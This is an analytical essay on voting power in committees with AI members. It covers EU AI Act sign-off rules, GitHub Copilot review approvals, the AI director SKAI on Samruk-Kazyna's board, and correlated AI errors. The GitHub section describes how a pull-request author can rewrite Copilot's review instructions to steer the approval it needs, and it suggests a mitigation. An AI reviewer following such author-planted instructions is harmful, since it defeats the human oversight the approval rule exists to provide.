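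*Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* (2005) treats this multiplication as an axiom, called composition, and proves that only the Banzhaf index satisfies it together with two other axioms. These are transfer, which the Shapley–Shubik index also satisfies, and a requirement that nobody's power is negative and somebody's is positive. The product fails when an unbalanced group votes beside others, as with the AI panels, so the composition axiom has to exclude such cases.

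### What a gate does to the humans behind it

An AI veto reduces the power of every human whose decisions it can block. The two indices give different results on whether it also changes the humans' power relative to one another.

Suppose humans hold all three seats on the purchasing committee. H1 is still the chair with two votes, H2 and H3 have one vote each, and the rule is still [3; 2, 1, 1]. The chair's Penrose–Banzhaf power is 3/4, three times the 1/4 of each ordinary member. The company then adds an AI gate that must approve every purchase. A human's vote now matters only if the gate approves, so each human's power halves, to 3/8 for H1 and 1/8 for each of the others, and the ratio stays 3 to 1.

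Before the company adds the gate, the chair (H1) has a Shapley–Shubik index of 2/3 and each ordinary member (H2 and H3) has 1/6, a ratio of 4 to 1. With the gate, H2 is pivotal only when H1 and the gate have already joined and H3 has not. This happens in 2 of the 24 orderings, so H2 scores 1/12, as does H3. H1 and the gate split the remaining 10/12 equally because a purchase needs both of them. The chair's score is now 5/12, five times an ordinary member's.

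| AI gates | Penrose–Banzhaf: chair and ordinary member | Ratio | Shapley–Shubik: chair and ordinary member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 and 1/4 | 3 to 1 | 2/3 and 1/6 | 4 to 1 |
| One | 3/8 and 1/8 | 3 to 1 | 5/12 and 1/12 | 5 to 1 |
| Two | 3/16 and 1/16 | 3 to 1 | 3/10 and 1/20 | 6 to 1 |

Each further gate adds one to the Shapley–Shubik ratio and leaves the Penrose–Banzhaf ratio alone.

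Felsenthal, Machover and Zwicker (1998) turned this difference into a test in *The Bicameral Postulates and Indices of a Priori Voting Power*. Their bicameral postulate requires the ratios between members' powers in an assembly to stay the same whether the assembly decides alone or as one of two chambers with no members in common. An AI gate acts as a one-member second chamber, so the postulate applies to this committee, and the Shapley–Shubik index fails it.

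The postulate is convincing for influence power when the gate votes independently of the humans. The gate then multiplies each human's chance of being decisive by its approval rate, so the chair gains no relative advantage. The 3 to 1 ratio would hold even if the gate approved 90% of purchases.

Straffin's shared probability supports the Shapley–Shubik index. If the gate and the humans judge purchases by similar standards, the gate's approval suggests that a purchase appeals to everyone. At least one of H2 and H3 will then probably vote yes, which makes the chair's vote decisive. If both vote yes, neither is decisive, because the chair needs only one of them. The chair's advantage then really does grow. The choice between the 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 ratios therefore depends on whether the AI gate's judgements resemble the humans', which the company's rules do not determine. Prize power doesn't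 have to satisfy the postulate either, because a gate that can withhold approval can also take a share of the prize.

For a company that only wants to know whether a gate has changed the balance of power among its human staff, the Penrose–Banzhaf ratios are the safer measure. With another index, the company might conclude that H2 and H3 had lost power relative to the chair even though nobody had changed the votes they hold.

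### Two people to confirm an identification

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires human sign-off for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance from features such as their faces. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, users of such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

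If an organisation assigns exactly two people to each case, action requires unanimity among three members, because the system must report a match and both people must confirm it. Each of the three has a Penrose–Banzhaf power of 1/4, so the humans have two-thirds of the normalised scores. Each person can always prevent action and has a power to initiate of 1/7.

The words "at least two" could allow a weaker procedure. Suppose four qualified people check each match and the organisation acts if any two confirm it. On a literal reading, two confirmations satisfy the rule even if the other two people reject the match. This is the earlier five-seat panel with a veto for A1, but with a human in A2's seat.

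| | Two people, both must confirm | Four people, any two must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| System's power | 0.25 | 0.6875 |
| Each person's power | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Each person's power to prevent | 1 | 0.27 |
| Chance that the people confirm a match, by coin toss | 25% | 69% |

Adding two people weakens the check, because no single person can now stop an identification. An organisation can avoid this by naming the two people in advance or treating any rejection as final.

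The system's veto is narrower than the numbers indicate, because it covers only actions based on the system's own identification. Someone who recognises a suspect in another way does not need a match to act. The two people guard against false matches but not missed ones, since they have nothing to confirm when the system reports no match.

Article 14 more broadly requires that overseers of any high-risk AI system be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse its output. An overseer who can reverse every output in either direction decides every case, so the overseer's a priori power is 1 and the system's is 0. These values may overstate the overseer's control in practice, because people can over-rely on the system. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay alert to this tendency.

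The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong identification in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty. Where the exemption applies, the number of people in the smallest winning coalition depends on other law and the organisation's own procedure.

The two-person requirement is not yet in force. The rules for this category of high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the date from 2 August 2026.

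### When an AI review counts as an approval

GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, lets projects apply a voting rule to code changes. A programmer proposes a change through a pull request, and the administrators of the project's code repository can require a certain number of approving reviews before anyone merges the change.

GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, also reviews pull requests. In August 2025, GitHub's documentation stated that Copilot always left comments, which never counted towards the required approvals, so it had no vote. On 1 September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced an option to count its approvals. The option is off by default and is still a public preview. According to GitHub's current documentation, once an administrator turns it on, Copilot's approval satisfies the approval requirement in the same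 way as a teammate's.

Suppose a repository has three human reviewers and requires two approvals. Anyone who does not approve counts as a no.

| Reviewers | Approvals required | Each human's power | Each human's power to prevent | Fewest humans who can approve a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Three humans and Copilot | 2 | 0.375 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Three humans and Copilot | 3 | 0.375 | 0.6 | 2 |

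If a repository that requires two approvals starts counting Copilot's, one human and Copilot can approve a change that used to need two humans. Raising the requirement to three restores the minimum of two humans. The Penrose–Banzhaf powers are identical under both settings, with humans holding 75% of the normalised scores, so a team that checked only those figures would miss the difference. If the repository requires one approval, Copilot can satisfy the rule without a human reviewer.

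Some of GitHub's other rules strengthen human control. Administrators can limit the files that Copilot may approve, for example by allowing it to approve changes to documentation but not to security code. The repository then has two decision rules, and the human share of voting power should be reported separately for each rather than averaged. Copilot's approval also lapses if the author adds new code afterwards. Human reviewers can veto a merge by requesting changes, although anyone with write permission can dismiss that review if the reviewer isn't available.

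GitHub Copilot can write code as well as review it. According to GitHub's documentation in July 2025, a person who had assigned a task to Copilot could not approve the resulting pull request if the repository required approvals, so a second person had to approve it. If a repository counted Copilot's own approval of such a change, one person could assign the task and Copilot could write and approve the code, with no second person involved.

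The author of a pull request can also influence how Copilot reviews it. Repositories can contain written instructions for Copilot, and it follows the version in the proposed change, not the version already in the project. GitHub presents this as a convenience for testing new instructions, but it also lets an author rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request that needs the reviewer's approval. The voting rule would still count Copilot's approval as a separate vote. An administrator could reduce the risk by excluding the instruction files from those Copilot may approve, so that any change to them needs human approvals.

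## A board with an AI director: Kazakhstan's Samruk-Kazyna fund

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) on its board of directors. The fund owns state companies such as the national railway, and Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, puts its assets at $96 billion. The fund has given SKAI a vote, so its voting power can be calculated in the same way as for the invented panels.

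### The board's size since September 2025

Kazakhstan's government is the fund's only shareholder and elects its directors. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report, SKAI joined the board on 26 September 2025 and took part in six of the seven remaining meetings that year. The board decides by simple majority.

The day before SKAI joined the board, the government removed Kanat Sharlapayev, an assistant to the president, which left six people, according to *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025), a notice from the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE). SKAI brought the board back to seven members. It grew to eight on 20 December, when the government elected Yerbolat Dossayev, a deputy head of the presidential administration. KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) gives the new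 total as "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is counted.

Dossayev left in March 2026. A month later the government elected Nurlan Baibazarov, another presidential assistant, bringing the board back to eight (KASE, *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed*, 2026).

| Period | Humans | Seats including SKAI | Majority of all seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April to 25 September 2025 | 7 | 7 (no SKAI) | 4 |
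| 26 September to 19 December 2025 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 20 December 2025 to 25 March 2026 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 26 March to 23 April 2026 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| From 24 April 2026 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

Samruk-Kazyna's online *Board of Directors* list still showed seven humans and SKAI in late August 2026. On 11 November, the National Security Committee detained one of the seven, the fund's chief executive Nurlan Zhakupov, on suspicion of corruption. Vedomosti's *Почему в Казахстане задержали руководителей суверенного фонда и железной дороги* (2026) reported that investigators did not disclose the circumstances. On 1 December, the government appointed Zhenis Kassymbek, until then the mayor of Astana, as chief executive, according to Kazpravda.kz's *Назначен председатель правления «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026). The board will stay at eight members if Kassymbek takes Zhakupov's seat and drop to seven if the seat stays empty.

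More changes may follow. On the day of Kassymbek's appointment, President Tokayev criticised the fund's "ineffective boards of directors", in Kemelova's paraphrase, and gave the government a month to prepare reforms.

### Director or adviser?

The fund's descriptions of SKAI's role are not fully consistent. Its October 2025 announcement, *First in the Region*, introduced a "digital independent member" with voting rights, and Zhakupov commented that technology and people were starting to make decisions together. But the *Board of Directors* chapter of the fund's sustainability report counts only four independent directors, all human. If SKAI were a fifth, independent directors would hold 62.5% of the seats, more than the 60% that the fund's governance code recommends as an upper limit.

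Samruk-Kazyna writes in its annual report that the board used AI to process information, analyse data and prepare recommendations. That is an adviser's work, and an adviser without a vote scores zero on every index. But the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), an official account of SKAI's first meeting, says the system generated "recommendations and decisions on each agenda item". At that meeting SKAI presented figures showing that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, which a staff analyst could have done without a seat on the board.

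SKAI's voting record would help to settle the question, but the annual report's table of meetings lists only attendance. The nearest thing to a record is what Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, said at a government briefing in January 2026, as reported in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). He said that SKAI prepares a conclusion on each question and bases its decision on it, and that both SKAI and the other directors had voted in favour on practically every question. He also said that meetings usually cover three to seven questions, so SKAI would have cast between 18 and 42 votes over six meetings.

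This record is close to useless as evidence of influence, because no single vote is decisive when all the directors agree. It is also unclear why SKAI agreed so often. Committees examine proposals before the full board votes, so weak ones may never get that far. The fund also trained SKAI on board documents going back to 2008, so it might tend to approve proposals similar to those that earlier boards approved. A list of the proposals that SKAI opposed, with its reasons, would be more useful than the count of its yes votes.

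In 2025, the board held 16 of its 21 meetings by absentee vote, without directors gathering. If directors receive SKAI's conclusion before voting, some may defer to it, and the voting rule would not reflect that influence.

### A regulator's objection

Kazakh company law may not allow SKAI to be a director. The minority shareholders' association QAMS asked the country's financial market regulator about this and published the reply. According to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, the regulator answered that under Article 54(1) of the law on joint-stock companies only a natural person (a human being) can be a director, and that this rule is mandatory for every joint-stock company, whoever owns it. The regulator added that an independent director must be able to exercise professional judgement and bear personal responsibility, and that the fund's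 governance code has no provisions on AI.

An exemption for the fund looks hard to defend, because Samruk-Kazyna states that it sets its criteria for choosing directors under the same law. But the regulator's letter is not a court judgment, and QAMS, which published it, had already opposed the appointment. QAMS also asked the Prosecutor General for a legal assessment. By late August, seven months after the letter became public, the government had not removed SKAI from the board.

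If SKAI's votes were void, only the results it decided would be in doubt. On a board of seven, these are the proposals that passed because SKAI voted yes when the six humans split three to three. On a board of eight, they are the proposals that failed because SKAI voted no when the seven humans favored them four to three. If Ospanov's account is accurate, there can have been few such cases. A court might still object to the board's composition, whatever the vote counts.

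### How SKAI's seat changes the human directors' power

With eight seats and five votes needed, a director's vote is decisive when exactly four of the other seven vote yes. That happens in 35 of 128 combinations, so each director, including SKAI, has a Penrose–Banzhaf power of 35/128 = 0.273. Without SKAI, the seven humans would need four votes, and each would have a power of 20/64 = 0.3125. SKAI's seat reduces each human's power by an eighth.

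SKAI can overrule the human majority on this board only by blocking a proposal. If four humans support a proposal and three oppose it, SKAI can block it by voting no. If only three humans support it, SKAI's yes brings the total to four, which is not enough to pass it. The overruling rate is 35/128 × 1/2, or about 14%.

For the same reason, it is harder for the board to act. A motion passes in 93 of the 256 possible combinations of votes, or 36%, compared with 50% for seven humans alone. Coleman's measure of each human's power to prevent action rises from 0.3125 to 0.376, while his measure of the power to initiate action falls from 0.3125 to 0.215.

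The effect is different when SKAI sits with six humans, as it did in the autumn of 2025. Four of the seven votes are enough to pass a proposal, so SKAI decides the result only when the humans split three to three, which happens in 20 of the 64 possible combinations of their votes. The overruling rate is zero because in those cases the humans have no majority to overrule. Each human's power is 0.3125, the same as if the six humans sat without SKAI.

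So the arrival or departure of one human turns SKAI from a tie-breaker into a possible blocker, even though SKAI's own rights have not changed. A single absence might do the same. Dossayev missed all three meetings between his election and the end of 2025, which left at most seven directors voting. If a decision needs a majority of those voting, the board was working as a seven-seat board at those meetings. If it needs a majority of all eight seats, every absence has the same effect as a no vote.

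The human directors are also not interchangeable in practice. Before Zhakupov's detention, three of them were the prime minister, a presidential assistant and a government-appointed chief executive, while the other four were independent directors. Without SKAI, the four independents could have passed any proposal they agreed on. With SKAI on the board, they needed a fifth vote, from SKAI or one of the other three humans. There is no evidence that the directors voted in these blocs.

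### If the chair can break ties

Eight directors can split four to four. Under simple majority rule, the proposal would normally fail, but many boards give the chair a casting vote to break the tie. Whether Samruk-Kazyna's chair, Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov, has one depends on the fund's charter, so the following figures are hypothetical.

| Board | Each director, no casting vote | Chair with a casting vote | Every other director |
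|---|---|---|---|
| Six humans | 0.3125 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Six humans and SKAI | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| Seven humans | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| Seven humans and SKAI | 0.273 | 0.547 | 0.234 |

A casting vote has no effect on a board of seven if everyone votes, because seven votes cannot tie. When SKAI joins seven humans, ties become possible, and the chair's power rises from 0.3125 to 0.547 while every other human's falls to 0.234. The chair gains even if SKAI has no particular tendency to agree with him, because the gain comes from the number of seats. If SKAI joins six humans instead, ties become impossible, the chair loses half his power, and the other humans gain some.

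The rise in the chair's power is an example of the paradox of new members, which Steven Brams and Paul Affuso described in 1976. Adding a member to a voting body can increase an existing member's power even though that member gains no votes. The paradox can also occur without a casting vote. Suppose three humans hold 3, 2 and 2 votes under the rule [4; 3, 2, 2]. Any two of them can pass a proposal, so each has a power of 1/2. The body then admits an AI system with one vote and raises the quota to keep it just above half, which gives [5; 3, 2, 2, 1]. The human with three votes now has a power of 5/8, and the other two have 3/8 each.

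With a casting vote on the eight-seat board, SKAI's vote matters only when the chair is in a minority of three among the seven humans. If SKAI votes with him, the result is a tie, which he breaks in his own favour. If SKAI votes with the other four, they win. SKAI's vote therefore overrules a human majority in about 12% of cases, always to the chair's advantage. The prime minister, the presidential assistant and the chief executive could, with SKAI's vote, pass a proposal that all four independent directors opposed.

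When the chair gets a casting vote, SKAI's share of the normalised scores falls from 12.5% to 10.7%, so the humans' combined share rises slightly. But only the chair's share rises, and the other six humans' shares fall. An analyst who looked only at the combined human share would miss this.

The prime minister also has influence outside the voting rules. He leads the government that elects the directors, and the fund's charter, as amended by the Government of Kazakhstan's *Изменения и дополнения в Устав АО «Самрук-Қазына»* (2021), provides for ending their terms early.

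### Whose vote is SKAI's?

Several organisations could affect how SKAI votes. It runs on AlemLLM, a Kazakh language model that belongs to the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence, according to BAQ.KZ. Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies, developed the supercomputer that SKAI runs on, according to an appendix to Samruk-Kazyna's annual report. The fund supplied the board documents used to train SKAI. One of the fund's managers described SKAI's voting to the press, and the board's job includes supervising the fund's management.

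The formal rule, which counts SKAI as a separate eighth member, may therefore be the wrong description, although none of this shows that anyone directs SKAI's votes. If SKAI always voted with the chief executive, that person would control two of the eight votes. The chief executive's vote would then be decisive when three or four of the other six humans voted yes, which happens in 35 of 64 combinations, or 0.547. This equals the sum of the two members' separate powers, 0.273 + 0.273. Under the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, any two members who merge their votes have the sum of their separate powers, but this need not hold for three or more.

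The next table gives the results for other assumptions about SKAI on the eight-seat board. Unless a row mentions a casting vote, a tie defeats the proposal.

| How SKAI votes | Chief executive | Chair | Each other human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| With the chief executive | 0.547 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| With the chair | 0.234 | 0.547 | 0.234 |
| With the chair, who also has a casting vote | 0.156 | 0.781 | 0.156 |
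| Always yes | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| Always no | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 |

The "always yes" row is the closest to what Ospanov described. If SKAI approves everything, the seven humans have the same power they would have without it, because any four of them can pass a proposal in either case. But on a board with six humans, its vote would turn every three–three split into an approval.

In the rows where SKAI follows a person, a human determines every vote, so the board is in one sense under full human control. By headcount, humans still hold seven of the eight seats, or 87.5%. Neither measure would show the other six directors that one colleague's power had doubled, because a human share measures how power is divided between people and AI systems, not how it is divided among people.

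A directed vote could also defeat the fund's rule on conflicts of interest. According to Samruk-Kazyna, a director with a conflict does not vote on the matter, and the minutes note this. But if the chief executive stepped aside from a vote on their own bonus, a SKAI that followed the chief executive would still vote. The fund could close this gap by requiring SKAI to step aside whenever a person with authority over its instructions has to, and on decisions about Kazakhtelecom. It could also publish who can change SKAI's instructions, and whether anyone can see its conclusion or ask it for another before the vote goes into the minutes.

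Another difficulty is that the regulator's letter ties a director's role to personal responsibility. A person who directed SKAI's vote would gain the power of a second seat, but the minutes would record the vote as SKAI's, and SKAI cannot bear the consequences.

### SKAI and other AI in boardrooms

In late 2026, SKAI's formal vote is still an exception. Aiden Insight in Abu Dhabi and Alice Ing in New South Wales joined their boards without a formal vote, and the Kazakh regulator interprets Kazakh law much as Freshfields interprets the law in most of Europe. Samruk-Kazyna claims only to be the first in Central Asia.

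The practical difference between an AI adviser and an AI director is smaller than the difference in their formal roles. An adviser that the directors always follow has more effect on decisions than a voting director that always agrees with them. Vital, which apparently had a veto at Deep Knowledge Ventures, contrasts most clearly with SKAI, which any four of its six fellow directors could outvote in the autumn of 2025.

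Samruk-Kazyna is also extending AI into the work that precedes a vote. It is building AI assistants for procurement, finance, investments, risk management, legal services and other areas, and plans to combine them in a single assistant called SKAI. If the same system drafted an investment proposal, assessed its legal risks and then voted on it as a director, the voting rule would reflect only the last step. The earlier steps would be agenda control in Moon and Boudreaux's sense.

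AI could also affect who sits on the board. Samruk-Kazyna's annual report lists AI tools for assessing the performance of boards of directors among the fund's new governance measures. The fund considers assessments of its own board when deciding whether to re-elect directors or end their terms early. For the 2025 assessment, the directors and the corporate secretary's staff filled in a questionnaire themselves. If AI tools took over that task, they could influence the careers of the seven people who vote beside SKAI without changing any voting power index.

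## When votes are not independent coin tosses

The Penrose–Banzhaf calculation assumes that every other member votes yes half the time and that members vote independently. Ospanov reported that SKAI and the human directors on Samruk-Kazyna's board voted yes on almost every question, contrary to the first assumption. AI members make the second assumption especially doubtful, because a supplier can install the same program in two seats or have it advise every human on a committee.

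### Two AI members that vote alike

Suppose A1 and A2 on the five-seat panel run on the same model and always vote the same way. The charter still lists five members with one vote each and a quota of three. In practice, A1 and A2 act as one member with two votes, so the rule is [3; 2, 1, 1, 1].

The AI pair's power is 0.75, as calculated earlier for AI systems that vote as a bloc. H1's vote is decisive only if H2 and H3 agree and the AI pair votes the opposite way. That happens in a quarter of cases, so each human's power falls from 0.375 to 0.25. The humans' share of the normalised scores falls from 60% to 50%. The overruling rate doubles, from 3/16 to 3/8, because the pair sides with a lone human half the time instead of a quarter of the time.

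The humans on the seven-seat panel with four AI members do much worse. They have 43% of the normalised scores if everyone votes independently, but zero if the four AI members always vote alike, because those four then decide every vote.

Most pairs of AI members will fall somewhere between independence and perfect agreement. Let $a$ be the probability that A1 and A2 vote the same way on the five-seat panel, with each still voting yes half the time. When they agree, H1's vote is decisive in a quarter of cases. When they disagree, their votes cancel out, and H1's vote is decisive in half of cases. Each human's power is therefore

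$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{a}{4},$$

and the overruling rate is $3a/8$.

| Chance that A1 and A2 agree | Each human's power | Overruling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0.375 | 19% |
| 70% | 0.325 | 26% |
| 90% | 0.275 | 34% |
| 100% (identical) | 0.25 | 38% |

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Two members who are usually right will usually agree, even if they have nothing else in common. To test whether AI systems are independent, researchers therefore check whether the systems make mistakes on the same cases.

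Li and Hai (2026) ran the experiment closest to a committee vote, reported in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. From these votes they estimated the correlation between the hidden scores behind two models' votes, where 0 means that the scores are unrelated and 1 that they move together exactly. When they sampled the same model repeatedly with some randomness, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority of three samples was hardly better than a single vote. Pairs of open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Two members with that correlation who each approve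 half of all proposals would agree about 70% of the time, as shown in the second row of the table.

Choosing the two AI members from different companies may not make them more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. The models were right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Across six leading models, errors were about as correlated between providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models from Google (0.40).

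If two members are each 92% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. With independent errors, the figure would be 8%. Suppose two humans on the panel are right, the third is wrong, and the AI members' errors don't depend on how the humans split. Both AI members will be wrong, and overrule the correct majority, in about 5% of such cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. The overruling rates in the table are too high for questions like these, because humans who are often right would agree with accurate AI members much more often than members who vote by coin toss would.

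Better models seem to be more alike in their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they had different developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Agreement on wrong answers was higher still for legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less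 than the best single model's 90.5%.

AI members' errors may be more correlated in unfamiliar cases. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared six models' forecasts of events from before and after their training data ended. The average correlation between their errors was 0.42 for the earlier events and 0.62 for the later ones. A committee's hardest proposals often involve situations that arose after the models' training data ended.

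People's votes are not independent either, but they seem to be less alike than those of AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about what follows from a short text, using 100 people's answers to each question as the standard. The nine models gave as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent voters, depending on the dataset, while the same measure for the human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8. When all nine models agreed on the main dataset, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been wrong in about one such case in 10,000. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), six language models each agreed with the majority of the other systems tested in 87–95% of comparisons, but with human experts in 74–82%. The two ranges come from different sets of comparisons, so the gap is approximate.

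A committee can make its AI members' errors less correlated by mixing very different models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and adding five of them to the six leading models improved majority voting slightly. On one of the two test sets, three leading models alone did better than the mixture. A charter that only requires two suppliers therefore guarantees little. Whoever appoints the AI members should test them on the same past cases and compare their mistakes.

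### Humans who follow an adviser

Suppose three humans decide by majority, and an AI system without a vote gives all of them the same recommendation. Each human adopts it 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. A human then votes as the system advised with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the outcome matches the advice if at least two of the three do so:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972.$$

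A human's vote is decisive when the other two members disagree. The probability of this is now 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, compared with 0.5 without the adviser.

| Chance that each human adopts the advice | Outcome matches the advice | Each human's chance of being decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 65% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 84% | 0.375 |
| 80% | 97% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

In every row, both indices still give the AI system zero and each human an equal score. Kaniovski states in *Voting power as a probability when votes are not independent* that influence by means other than casting a vote is not voting power, although it may raise or lower voting power indirectly. Here such influence lowers each human's chance of being decisive by almost two-thirds.

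The AI adviser can also be scored under a different definition of power. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a voter's power as the chance that the result is yes when the voter votes yes, minus the chance that it is yes when the voter votes no. Treating the AI system's recommendation as a vote gives 0.972 − 0.028 = 0.944, close to a dictator's score of 1.

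The same subtraction for H1's vote gives 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82, but changing H1's vote alone would change the result in only 18% of cases. The two figures would be equal if votes were independent. Here, if H1 votes yes, the advice was probably yes, so H2 and H3 probably voted yes too. The subtraction works for the adviser because nothing else in the example affects what it recommends.

The humans' success rates rise at the same time. Each human gets the result they voted for 91% of the time with the adviser and 75% without it.

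The adviser also makes the humans' votes correlated, even if the humans never speak to each other. Each pair of human votes has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) examines the general link between an opinion leader's influence and the standard measures of correlation. An auditor could therefore look for a common adviser in the voting record, although a high correlation could also mean that the humans share the same views.

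The result is the same if each human has a private assistant and all three assistants run on one model that gives the same advice. With three unrelated assistants, the votes are independent again and each human's vote is decisive half the time. Each assistant still determines its human's vote 80% of the time, so its power is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Several AI advisers are less able to check each other when their errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong together about once in twenty million questions. This rises to about once in 2,000 with a correlation of 0.2, and about once in 66 with a correlation of 0.5. Whenever all 14 are wrong, the humans would see only a unanimous recommendation.

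The 80% in the example is an assumption. The true figure has to come from experiments on how far people defer to AI or from the committee's own records, because a charter cannot supply it.

### Gates that nearly always approve

The calculation that gives the human signatory a power of 1/8 in the payment chain assumes that each of the three AI gates rejects half the payments it checks. Gates in real use seldom reject that many. If each independently approves 95% of payments, all three approve $0.95^3 \approx 86\%$ of them, and the human is decisive for that share. The human's power to initiate action, as Coleman defines it, rises from 1/15 to 3/4.

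Correlation between the gates also helps the human here, whereas correlation between two AI members on the panel reduced each human's power.

| Gates | Chance that the human is decisive |
|---|---|
| Independent, each approves 50% | 12.5% |
| Identical, approve 50% | 50% |
| Independent, each approves 95% | 86% |
| Identical, approve 95% | 95% |

Under majority rule, a high approval rate makes each vote less likely to be decisive. If each member of the five-seat panel independently votes yes with probability $p$, a member's vote is decisive with probability $6p^2(1-p)^2$, which is 0.375 when $p$ is 50% and 0.014 when $p$ is 95%. On Samruk-Kazyna's eight-seat board, each director has a Penrose–Banzhaf power of 0.273, but if every director independently approved 95% of proposals, each director's vote would be decisive only about once in 280 proposals.

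The 86% figure means that the human could stop 86% of payments by refusing to sign. It does not show that the human has good control, because a signatory who approves everything has the same opportunities to refuse and never uses them. If the human also approves 95% of payments, each gate is decisive as often as the human, and the human's share of the total returns to a quarter.

A high approval rate can also mean that the gates catch few bad payments. Li and Hai showed that when AI systems make correlated errors, requiring all of them to approve gives less protection than it appears to. Suppose each gate approves 20% of bad payments. With independent errors, 0.8% of bad payments would pass all three. In their model, a correlation of 0.6 raises this to about 6%, and identical gates would let through the full 20%. The human then has more decisions to make, and more of them involve bad payments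 that all three gates approved.

Li and Hai also tested whether knowing the correlations helps in choosing how many approvals to require. Most of the improvement over simple majority came from accounting for whether a wrong approval or a wrong rejection was worse. Modelling the correlations added a smaller gain, but it changed the best threshold in 41% of cases.

### The dispute over a priori measures

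Critics of voting power indices made similar objections long before anyone proposed AI directors. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) argued that the indices either ignore members' preferences or include them in ways that give unstable results, and that they cannot account for who sets the agenda. An AI system that drafts the proposals a board votes on is a clear example of the second problem.

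Defenders answered that the indices suit questions of design, where nobody yet knows what the members will want. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, objected to the assumption that all possible "states of the world" are equally likely, because the result depends on how the analyst divides the world into states. Albert (2003), in *The Voting Power Approach*, made the same objection. For the five-seat panel, an analyst can treat the 32 combinations of votes as equally likely, which makes each vote decisive with probability 0.375, or treat the six possible totals of yes votes as equally likely, which gives 0.2. The second figure is the Shapley–Shubik score, because Straffin's shared probability makes the six totals equally likely.

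Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, replied that the choice is not arbitrary. Among 20 voters, only one combination has everyone voting yes, but 184,756 combinations have exactly ten yes votes. Someone who knew nothing about the voters would not offer the same odds on both results. Felsenthal and Machover accept that equal probabilities can lead to contradictions when there are infinitely many possibilities, but regard them as safe for a finite list of clearly separate events.

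Their answer is convincing for 20 strangers, but it depends on knowing which votes are separate events. If one model holds two seats on a five-seat panel, there are 16 possible combinations of votes instead of 32. Felsenthal and Machover would count the shared model as information about the members, which an a priori measure has to ignore. Human committees have no exact equivalent, since even very similar members are different people, so the question rarely came up.

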